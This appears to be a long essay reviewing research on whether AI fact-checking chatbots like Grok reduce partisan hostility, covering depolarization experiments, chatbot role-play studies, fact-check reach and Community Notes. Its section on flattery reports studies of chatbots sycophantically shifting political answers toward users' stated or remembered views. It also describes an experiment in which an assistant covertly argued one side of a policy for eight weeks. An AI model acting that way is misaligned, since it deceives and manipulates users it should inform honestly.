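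The measure of partisan animosity averaged a feeling thermometer with a test involving real money, in which each participant had 50 cents to divide with a stranger from the other party. People who had received no treatment gave away an average of 17.6 cents, and the treatments raised this by 2.2 cents. On the thermometer, the average treatment reduced animosity by 5.0 points out of 100, about as much as animosity had risen in the United States over eight years.

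Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity. The four most effective relied on likeable people or a shared identity. A video of pairs of British people who bond despite their political disagreements reduced animosity the most, by 10.5 points. It was followed by a text arguing that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict (10.2), a text about a shared American identity (9.2), and videos in which people talk about what others miss about them (9.0).

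Five treatments corrected misperceptions of the other party, and their results varied widely:

| What the treatment corrected | Rank among 25 for reducing animosity | Effect on support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|
| How extreme opponents are on immigration, and how far they dehumanize the other side (video) | 5th | Fell by 2.2 points |
| How many opponents support undemocratic actions | 7th | Fell by 5.8 points |
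| Whether opponents would accept disasters, such as many COVID-19 deaths, to win an election | 8th | Rose |
| How far apart the parties are on policy (chatbot) | 16th | No significant fall |
| How many opponents would resist state laws that could benefit the participant's party | 17th | No significant fall |

The chatbot treatment looks most like an AI fact arbiter. It asked people to guess where Democrats and Republicans stood on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really were. This reduced animosity by 3.3 points. A treatment that gave similar information without a chatbot reduced it by 3.4 points, so there is no sign that the chatbot format helped. However, this chatbot mainly ran a quiz, and a modern language model could also discuss why people had guessed wrong.

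The fifth-ranked video showed Democrats and Republicans reacting as they learned that the other side was less extreme than they had thought, so viewers saw sympathetic people as well as a correction. An arbiter that gave only the survey figures would lose any effect those people had.

Corrections did most to reduce support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. Telling participants how few of their opponents supported such practices reduced participants' own support by 5.8 points, more than any other treatment. A plausible reason is that people excuse rule-breaking by their own side when they expect the other side to break the rules first. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of correction also works on elected politicians,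 who have more opportunity to act on such views.

Treatments that made people less hostile did not reliably reduce their support for undemocratic practices. Academics who study polarization had predicted a correlation of 0.46 between a treatment's effects on these two outcomes, but the actual correlation was 0.25. The correlation between effects on animosity and effects on support for political violence was about zero. Correcting the belief that opponents would accept disasters to win reduced animosity but increased support for undemocratic practices. An arbiter could therefore reduce animosity without reducing support for undemocratic practices, or the reverse.

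### Doubts about these corrections

Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) followed 9,810 people over time and found that their perceptions of the other party varied widely from one survey to the next. The researchers infer that these perceptions are weakly held and unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. They also calculate that, for many people, ordinary fluctuation would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month.

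Some of this variation may be noise from people who are only guessing, as with the question about Marmite. That would further weaken the case for corrections, because someone who is guessing has no firm false belief to correct. The hostility may have come first and led to the guess.

Dias and colleagues also reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence for these corrections to be weak. In their own experiments with 2,846 people, they corrected beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. None of these corrections had a consistent effect on animosity or on support for violence or undemocratic practices.

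The last of these results conflicts with the megastudy's best result for corrections. The megastudy had roughly a thousand people in each treatment and more than five thousand in its comparison group, so a good correction probably does have some effect immediately afterwards. But the megastudy's follow-up supports Dias and colleagues on how long the effect lasts. Two weeks later, only 7 percent of the treatments' effect on support for undemocratic practices remained.

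Competing messages are another problem. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, as they almost always do outside an experiment. Someone who learns from a chatbot that most Republicans reject political violence may see a clip that evening of a Republican threatening it, and will probably remember the clip more easily.

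### How long the warmth lasts

The effects of treatments that warm people's feelings towards the other party wear off quickly, whether or not the treatments correct anything. In the megastudy, 32 percent of the effect on animosity remained after two weeks, although the researchers retested only ten of the treatments that had worked, including the seven strongest. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, close to the megastudy's average, and the effect decayed within two weeks. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* reports that three-quarters of the effect was gone after one week.

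Using an arbiter every day might seem to avoid this problem. If each use reduced animosity by 5.4 points, the reductions added up, and three-quarters of any reduction disappeared within a week, then with weekly use the reduction would eventually peak at 7.2 points after each use and fall to 1.8 just before the next. With daily use, it would build up to about 30 points.

Holliday and colleagues tested whether effects add up like this. In one experiment, 3,500 people received different numbers of treatments in one sitting. In another, with more than 5,000 people, some received a repeat treatment later. Neither produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions. The researchers did not test anything like daily use over several months, but if a second treatment adds little on the same day or later, the 30-point figure is unrealistic.

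Westwood, the senior researcher, blames political and media systems that reward outrage with votes and viewers. He and his co-authors conclude that lasting progress will probably require changing those incentives and how politicians behave. They think genuine dialogue between opponents works better than anything else, but it is hard to organise for millions of people. Other researchers have tried having a chatbot play the opponent, partly for this reason.

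### Chatbots that speak for the other side

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people want to avoid talking with political opponents. It offered 608 Americans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and time spent thinking about their own death. The typical participant found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death when the opponent was human, and 5.1 minutes when a chatbot played a typical opponent.

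In the next study, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking such a chatbot what its side thought about environmental policy. Beforehand, Democrats believed that the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican was mildly in favour. After the conversation, people estimated the other side's views more accurately and rated that side 4.3 points more warmly. The people whose estimates improved most also warmed most to the other side.

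This study had no comparison group, but a later one did. Among 1,104 Democrats, those who talked for five minutes with a chatbot playing a Republican rated Republicans 9.75 points higher than those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. That is almost as large as the best treatment's effect in the megastudy, although the two studies measured animosity differently. A week later the difference was one point, too small to distinguish from zero. In a second analysis, better suited to a sample with many ratings near zero, about a fifth of the effect remained.

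The content of the conversations probably mattered more than their friendliness. The researchers had a language model score every conversation, and the chatbots playing opponents differed from the cats-and-dogs chatbot mainly in offering views that contradicted the stereotype of the other party. This fits the idea that correcting people's picture of their opponents reduces hostility, although the researchers did not randomly vary the content.

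The chatbots were also inaccurate. On a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, real Republicans averaged 3.7, while the chatbot playing a Republican scored 3.1. The Democratic chatbot erred in the opposite direction. Democrats still learned from the Republican chatbot because their own guesses were even further off. Republicans learned less because they started with a fairly accurate picture of Democrats. An arbiter that exaggerates each party's views in the same way could mislead the people who understand their opponents best.

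In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot defies expectations. Each of 1,983 American partisans chose a political issue, explained their position on it and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot claimed to support either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers compared the other three versions with the one that claimed to share the participant's party and agreed with them, because that is the most familiar kind of political conversation.

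The researchers measured the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party, which averaged 47.5 points beforehand. It fell by 5.3 points when an "opponent" agreed with the participant, mostly because people felt warmer towards the other party. It fell by 3.1 points when an "ally" disagreed, but about three-quarters of that came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. It also fell by 3.0 points when an "opponent" disagreed, but this effect disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

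None of the conversations detectably changed how extreme participants' own positions on the issue were. Participants became less hostile because they came to see the parties as closer together. At least a month later, the differences in feelings had disappeared. Participants also found the three less familiar conversations less satisfying than talking with an ally who agreed, and they were less willing to have similar discussions again.

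These results apply only loosely to an AI fact arbiter, because the chatbots were pretending to be partisans and neither experiment asked them to settle a dispute. Only an arbiter that people associate with a party can surprise them by disagreeing with its own side, as Grok did when it contradicted Musk about the Minneapolis video. But if the experiment is a guide, conservatives who hear Grok rule against conservatives may mostly feel a little cooler towards their own side, and no warmer towards Democrats.

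### Removing hostility instead of correcting it

Another way to reduce animosity is to show people less of it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign, without the company's cooperation, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model, which identified political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

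The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the remaining seven, it moved these posts far down the feed for some participants, which cut their exposure to them by 91 percent, and added more of the posts for others. The comparison groups' feeds were not changed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer at the end than their comparison group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points colder. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the true effect of seeing fewer could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants had not noticed a change in their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they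 thought the researchers wanted.

Two points is less than half the effect of an average treatment in the megastudy, but it came from ordinary browsing, without anyone having to read a lesson. A platform can also keep a feed changed for as long as it wants, though it is not known whether the effect would then grow. Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, which covers the version published in *Science*, quotes a psychologist who said the effect might dissipate or compound over time.

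This experiment corrected no facts, which makes it a useful comparison for the proposal to put AI fact arbiters on social media. When Grok replies that a claim in an angry post is false, the post stays in the feed, so readers see the hostility whether or not they read the correction. A language model that sorts posts may therefore reduce partisan animosity more than one that fact-checks them, even if it doesn't make people's beliefs more accurate.

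The two jobs overlap a little. One of the eight attitudes was biased evaluation of politicized facts, or refusing to accept facts that favour the other side. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a higher proportion of posts expressing this attitude felt colder towards the other party by the end of the study. An arbiter that discouraged people from writing such posts could reduce hostility among those who would have read them, but nobody has tested this.

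### How hostility shapes which facts people accept

The proposal for AI fact arbiters assumes that agreement on facts reduces hostility, but hostility may also influence which facts people accept. Rekker and Harteveld used a single survey, so they could not tell which came first. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2020), in *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans’ Political Beliefs*, got around this problem by measuring people's hostility to the other party in July 2019, before anyone had an opinion about COVID-19.

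In April 2020 they questioned the same people again, asking a random half how well President Trump was handling the pandemic and the other half how well "the United States" was handling it, on a scale from 1 to 4. The least hostile Democrats rated the country's response at 2.4 and Trump's at 2.0. The most hostile Democrats made almost no distinction between the two, rating them very low at 1.2 and 1.1. The most hostile Republicans also made no distinction, but rated both highly.

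The pandemic came later, so it cannot have caused the hostility. But the researchers did not assign hostility at random, so something else about hostile partisans, such as the news they watch, could explain part of the difference. How well a country is handling a pandemic is also partly a matter of judgement. *Affective Polarization and Misinformation Belief* (Jenke, 2024) deals more directly with factual beliefs. In two large American surveys, people who were more hostile to the other party were more likely to believe misinformation that suited their own side and less likely to believe misinformation that suited the other side. A survey experiment indicated that hostility was a cause of this pattern.

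A newer experiment found no evidence that reducing hostility helps people tell true from false, though it should if hostility makes them accept convenient falsehoods. In *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment* (Anderson, Byles and colleagues, 2026), making people feel better about the other party's supporters did not measurably change their willingness to share true or false news. A simple reminder to think about accuracy helped a little among people who share political news. Both results may be right, because the two experiments measured different things, and people can share a story they doubt or believe one they never share.

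In the megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues also asked participants about politically awkward facts, such as whether the president from the other party had been lawfully elected. Five of the 25 treatments made people less biased on these questions, and treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce this bias more, with a correlation of 0.45. Two treatments, the text about a shared American identity and a video about countries where democracy had collapsed, reduced denial of recent presidential election results, though neither explained how officials count votes. So some people who reject an election result can move closer to the facts without anyone correcting them, at least for a few minutes.

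## From single experiments to a whole society

Outside a survey, people see an AI fact arbiter's answer only if they think to ask for it or someone shows it to them. They also have to see its verdicts often enough that the effect of one does not fade before they see the next. The average effect in a single experiment is therefore weak evidence by itself of how an arbiter would affect a whole country.

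### Who sees a verdict

In late September 2026, before the American midterm elections, the AP-NORC polling centre surveyed 2,140 adults about AI. It found that 21 percent had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 percent had used it, or planned to, to decide whom to vote for (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 21 percent is a generous count of the people who might consult an arbiter, because it includes people who only planned to use AI, and because looking up a candidate's tax plan is different from asking whether a claim about it is true.

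Fact-checks by journalists reach even fewer of the people who need them. Fewer than 3 percent of the Americans who came across an article containing misinformation during the 2016 campaign also read the fact-check of it, according to earlier research that Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) cite in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*. For their own study, they searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 midterms on Twitter, and found them for only 63. The median fact-check came out four days after the rumour first appeared, and by then people had already published 79 percent of the posts about it. Even for the rumours that fact-checkers had covered, only 1.2 percent of posts linked to a fact-check.

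Left-leaning users shared most of the few fact-checks that circulated. About 4 percent of the left-leaning users in the data shared one, compared with 0.3 percent of the right-leaning users. Left-leaning users also posted 80 percent of the fact-checks of rumours that were popular on the right. Fact-checks in replies most often came from a left-leaning user answering a right-leaning one. So a conservative who saw a fact-check on Twitter that autumn had quite likely received it from an opponent during an argument.

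An AI arbiter does much to solve the problems of coverage and speed. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Only 3.3 percent of the posts people asked about ended up displaying a Community Note, and Grok gave about thirty answers for each post that did.

Reach is still a problem. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges from the first three months after X let users call Grok into a conversation, in spring 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, so few people besides the asker saw it. Over three-quarters of the users prompted Grok only once, and 1.5 percent did so five times or more. About 18 percent of the prompts were requests to verify something. Some of this may reflect curiosity in the first weeks, and people may have settled into steadier habits since.

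The study also shows that a fast arbiter does not guarantee a fast correction. The median request for Grok to verify a post came six hours after the post went up, by which time many others had read it and moved on.

The people who ask also differ from those who don't. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them. They expect that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to produce. This is a forecast by four political scientists, but it fits the polling and the data from X.

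Self-selection could make an arbiter more or less effective than experiments suggest. People who choose to ask probably pay more attention to the answer, and in the 2020 experiments with PolitiFact's articles, participants who read more carefully changed their beliefs more. But people who check claims may also have fewer false beliefs to correct. As an invented example, suppose a fifth of the public would ask about a rumour, and their belief in it averages 30 on a 100-point scale, while the rest would never ask and average 60. If the arbiter lowers the askers' belief by a third, to 20, the national average falls only from 54 to 52, because the people who believe the rumour most never ask.

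### A rough estimate from verdict to hostility

A rough estimate of how much one verdict would change feelings across a population relies partly on guesses, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Suppose 30 percent of adults see the verdict, which is more than the 21 percent in the poll, to allow for people who see an answer that someone else requested. Suppose it also shifts their rating of the politician or group concerned by half a point out of 100, the upper limit of what the 2020 fact-checks achieved. The average shift across the population is then at most 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 points.

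In the large competition between 25 depolarization treatments, participants averaged 68.1 on a 100-point scale of partisan animosity, with a standard deviation of 20.5. A shift of 0.15 points is less than one percent of that standard deviation. American animosity had risen by about 5 points over eight years, and at that pace 0.15 points is roughly three months of the increase.

The half-point effect is on feelings about a person or group named in a false claim, whereas the animosity scale measures hostility to the other party's supporters. A correction about a politician would affect that hostility only indirectly, so the true effect on hostility is probably smaller.

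A single verdict is also an unfair test of something people might consult for years. Suppose people see a new verdict every week, each verdict shifts their rating by half a point, and 66 percent of any shift survives to the following week, as it did for beliefs in the 2020 experiments. The total shift would grow over a few months to 0.5 / (1 − 0.66), or about 1.5 points, and then level off because each week's fading would cancel that week's gain.

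This assumes that every verdict moves the user in the same direction. A fair arbiter will sometimes clear a politician the user dislikes and sometimes confirm an accusation against that politician. If three verdicts in five make the user warmer towards the other side and two make them colder, four cancel out and only a fifth of the effect remains.

| Assumptions | Average shift (points out of 100) | As a share of the standard deviation |
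|---|---|---|
| One verdict, seen by 30% of adults | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| One verdict a week, seen by the same 30% | 0.44 | 2.2% |
| One verdict a week, seen by all adults | 1.47 | 7.2% |
| One a week, seen by the same 30%, with three in five reducing hostility | 0.09 | 0.4% |

The weekly figures may still be too high, since Holliday and colleagues found that repeating depolarization treatments adds little to their effect. They may be too low if a conversation with a chatbot moves people further than an article does. Doubling the effect of each verdict would double every number in the table, but the largest would still be under 3 points.

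### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a field experiment from November 2026, comes closer to everyday use than any survey. It concerned universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Participants evaluated an AI assistant in weekly surveys, which also asked whether the federal government should provide such an income. The assistant argued for one side of the question without saying so. At the end, participants answered three questions about the policy immediately before and after a chat built into the survey, the usual format of persuasion experiments. The researchers averaged the three answers into an index of how far people had moved towards the assistant's side.

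The eight weeks had little effect, even though the system was trying to persuade people. This counts against the idea that small nudges from a chatbot add up to a large change of opinion. An arbiter that only answers questions would presumably move policy opinions less. But hidden persuasion has to be gentle, and an open verdict with evidence might be more convincing. Opinions about a basic income also depend on values as much as facts.

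The result is more reassuring about another danger, that an owner might slightly bias an arbiter. If people hardly respond to a persistent hidden slant, the owner may gain less influence than critics fear, at least over opinions about policy.

The month of CNN changed Fox viewers' opinions more, which suggests that people need to learn a good deal they did not know, as well as have regular contact. Eight weeks is still short compared with the decades over which American parties drifted apart, and no experiment has lasted nearly that long.

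### Whether politicians would lie less

An arbiter could also improve politics without changing any voter's mind, if politicians expected it to catch their false claims. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, tested this on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where PolitiFact had a local partner. In the months before the November 2012 election, they sent three letters to about a third of the legislators, chosen at random. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact was operating in their state, described the damage a bad rating could do to their reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of its worst rating, "pants on fire". Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received no letters.

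The researchers then counted the legislators who, between late August and election day, received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had their accuracy questioned in the press. This happened to 5 of those who had received the warning (1.3 percent) and 22 of the others (2.8 percent). The letters did not seem to make legislators say less, because press coverage and the size of legislators' websites were about the same in all groups. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge that the legislators may have avoided specific, checkable claims.

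The relative reduction of about 55 percent is large, but it is based on very few people. If the letters had done nothing, about nine of the 27 legislators caught out would have been in the warned group, but only five were. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The difference was significant in their main analysis, but in a simpler test, the probability of a gap this large by chance was just under 7 percent. After the election they found no significant effect on PolitiFact ratings, as one would expect if the fear wore off after the vote.

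Even so, deterrence may be the most promising way for an arbiter to have a large effect, because one politician who drops a false claim spares everyone who would have heard it. Human fact-checkers are too few to pose much of a threat. In the ten weeks of the study, PolitiFact's partners rated only 26 of the 1,169 legislators. An AI system could check every speech the legislators gave.

However, the letters threatened bad publicity. A chatbot that privately tells one voter that a legislator exaggerated does the legislator no harm, and a Grok reply with 44 views does very little. To deter a politician, an arbiter's verdicts would have to reach newspapers, opponents' advertisements or the top of the politician's own posts. The arbiter would also need a good enough reputation for an unfavorable verdict to embarrass the politician. Nobody has yet run an experiment like Nyhan and Reifler's with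 an AI checker.

A politician can also attack the checker. "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers," a presidential candidate's pollster said in 2012. When Paul Manafort disputed the crime figures in 2016, his objections removed about a third of the correction's effect on Trump supporters. A similar loss would reduce the rough estimate from 0.15 points to 0.10. Attacks repeated over years could do more damage by persuading one side to stop consulting the arbiter.

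Almost any fact-checker's record would provide material for such attacks. In the 2022 midterms, fact-checkers covered 52 percent of the rumours that were popular on the right and 21 percent of those popular on the left. Wack and colleagues found that most of this difference came from the kinds of claims involved. Fact-checkers covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, which they could test against official counts, but only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting, which often depended on a single person's account. After accounting for such differences, the researchers found little evidence of partisan selection. A campaign trying to discredit fact-checkers could quote the 52 and 21 percent figures without this explanation.

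Governments can do more than criticize an arbiter. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues think one of AI's largest political effects may come from states that control its development and build their preferred version of events into it. In such a country, an arbiter that everyone trusted would narrow the factual gap by bringing everyone to the government's position.

### Verdicts that spread through conversation

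The estimate counts only people who see a verdict themselves, but those people may tell others about it. James Druckman and colleagues argued in a 2018 article, *No need to watch*, that the effects of partisan media can spread through conversation to people who never watched the programmes. Corrections could spread the same way. If each person who sees a verdict tells one person who has not, and the listener moves half as far, the average shift rises from 0.15 to about 0.23 points.

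An AI can also take part in the conversation. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports that models adapted to the individual user can make beliefs in a network more accurate. This supports the idea that an arbiter could influence people who don't consult it.

However, what people pass on depends on why they asked. On X, users who called on Grok more than once were more likely than one-time users to want support in a debate or to challenge someone's view (18.6 percent of their prompts, compared with 10.3 percent), and less likely to ask whether something was true. The people who use a public arbiter most may therefore use it partly to win arguments, and a verdict used that way is unlikely to make anyone feel warmer towards the person who cited it.

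### Flattery, memory and rival arbiters

All these calculations assume that people on both sides get the same verdict. If the AI adjusts its answers to the person asking, the argument that chatbots work like the old television networks no longer holds. James Rosen-Birch complained in UnHerd that the *Financial Times* analysis ignored sycophancy.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more overconfident (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). The researchers warn that people like sycophantic chatbots and fail to notice the sycophancy, which could create AI "echo chambers". PsyPost reports that people enjoyed these conversations because the chatbot validated them. This weakens the hope that competition will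 produce honest arbiters, because customers who don't notice a chatbot's flattery have no reason to switch to a more candid one.

A chatbot can also lean towards a user who has not expressed any opinion. Companies now encourage people to let chatbots remember facts about them between conversations. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates cases where the user states a view from cases where the model knows only a label, such as the user's political identity, and has to guess the view. Models moved towards the user's stated or guessed view in both cases, although the combined effect of a stated view and a label was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks by invented people, either through its memory or through the custom instructions that users can write for it.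 ChatGPT inferred their politics and tailored its answers to match.

The size of the effect is harder to establish, but one recent measurement suggests it is modest. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested AI agents built on six models and gave some of them a memory that the user was a Republican. The first three sources in those agents' answers shifted to the right by the equivalent of swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The shift was statistically significant for two of the six models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A memory that the user was a Democrat produced a smaller shift to the left, perhaps because the sources already leaned left without it. Telling the agents that the user was a college professor or an estate agent had no significant effect.

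An AI arbiter could cite different sources to different users and still give them all the same verdict. Telling a Republican that a claim is false and citing a conservative newspaper that says so may be more persuasive than citing Reuters to everybody. This kind of personalization would help narrow the factual gap. It becomes harmful when the verdict also changes with the user, and the studies of sycophancy show that models' stances on political questions do change this way. Answers about easily checked facts are probably more resistant than opinions, but the questions that divide the parties often fall between checkable fact and opinion.

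People can also get different verdicts by choosing different arbiters, as Republicans and Democrats on X tend to do with Grok and Perplexity. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 ("false") to 100 ("true"), Republicans' belief in a claim is 60 and Democrats' is 30, and each group moves a fifth of the way towards its own arbiter's verdict. If the arbiters agree, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, whether the verdict is "true" or "false". If Grok's verdict is "true" and Perplexity's is "false", Republicans move to 68 and Democrats to 24, and the gap grows to 44.

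If the two bots agreed on 52.6 percent of posts and contradicted each other on 13.6 percent, the rates Renault and colleagues found, the agreed verdicts would narrow the average gap by about 3.2 points and the contradictory ones would widen it by 1.9. The contradictions would therefore cancel about three-fifths of the benefit. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that the arbiters always disagree along party lines. The gap narrows a great deal when each arbiter sides with the other party instead. But an arbiter that mostly confirmed the other side's claims would probably soon lose its users, so contradictions that suit each camp seem more likely to last.

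If each political camp relies on a different AI arbiter, both camps are still better off than they would be without one, provided the arbiters usually agree. Whether they keep agreeing depends on the companies that run them. If politicians openly attack one chatbot, users could move to its competitor, just as disputes over fact-checkers have pushed some people towards Community Notes.

### What Grok may replace

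An arbiter's net effect also depends on what people would have used without it. On X, that is largely Community Notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that notes have a moderately positive effect. The notes reduce the reach of false posts and lead some authors to delete them. In one study, medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate.

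Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou have evidence that Grok is drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator's description of their working paper, they used data from the three months before Grok arrived on X to project what participation would have been without it. In the three months after the launch, participation was below the projection on every measure they examined, including requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes. They speculate that chatbots may be a substitute for Community Notes, but say their data cannot show what caused the drop.

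A projection from three months of data can go wrong for many reasons, such as a quieter news season or a change in X's rules. Indicator itself describes Community Notes as already in gentle decline. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that one system crowds out the other on individual posts. After they accounted for popularity and topic, posts that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note. They regard Grok as an early complement to the notes. The two findings are compatible, since volunteers could lose interest in the programme as a whole without avoiding posts that Grok has dealt with. Both studies cover the first months after the launch, so neither shows what happened once people were used to Grok.

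If Grok replaces notes, the public loses some corrections that many people would have seen. X shows a note under the post itself, to everyone who comes across it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people see a false post and a note appears after 90,000 of them have gone. The note still reaches 10,000 people, which would take about 230 Grok replies at 44 views each. But notes are slow. In the study by Bobek and colleagues, the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to appear, and in 86 percent of the posts that eventually got one, somebody had asked Grok before it appeared.

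Grok can also tell readers that a doubted post is accurate. Volunteers may write notes saying so, but X's rules prevent those notes from appearing. They wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and X displayed none. Grok judged about half of the doubted posts to be true, so a reader who wants to know whether to believe an unwelcome but accurate claim will usually get help only from the chatbot.

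AI may make up for some of the lost volunteers. According to Indicator, AI systems wrote about 11 percent of the helpful notes on X in December 2025 and about 18 percent in early January 2026, and Indicator has since reported that eight AI bots write half of them. But X still relies on human ratings, which Zhou and Hou found were also falling. If too few people from both sides remain to rate notes, hardly any will reach the public, however many the bots write.
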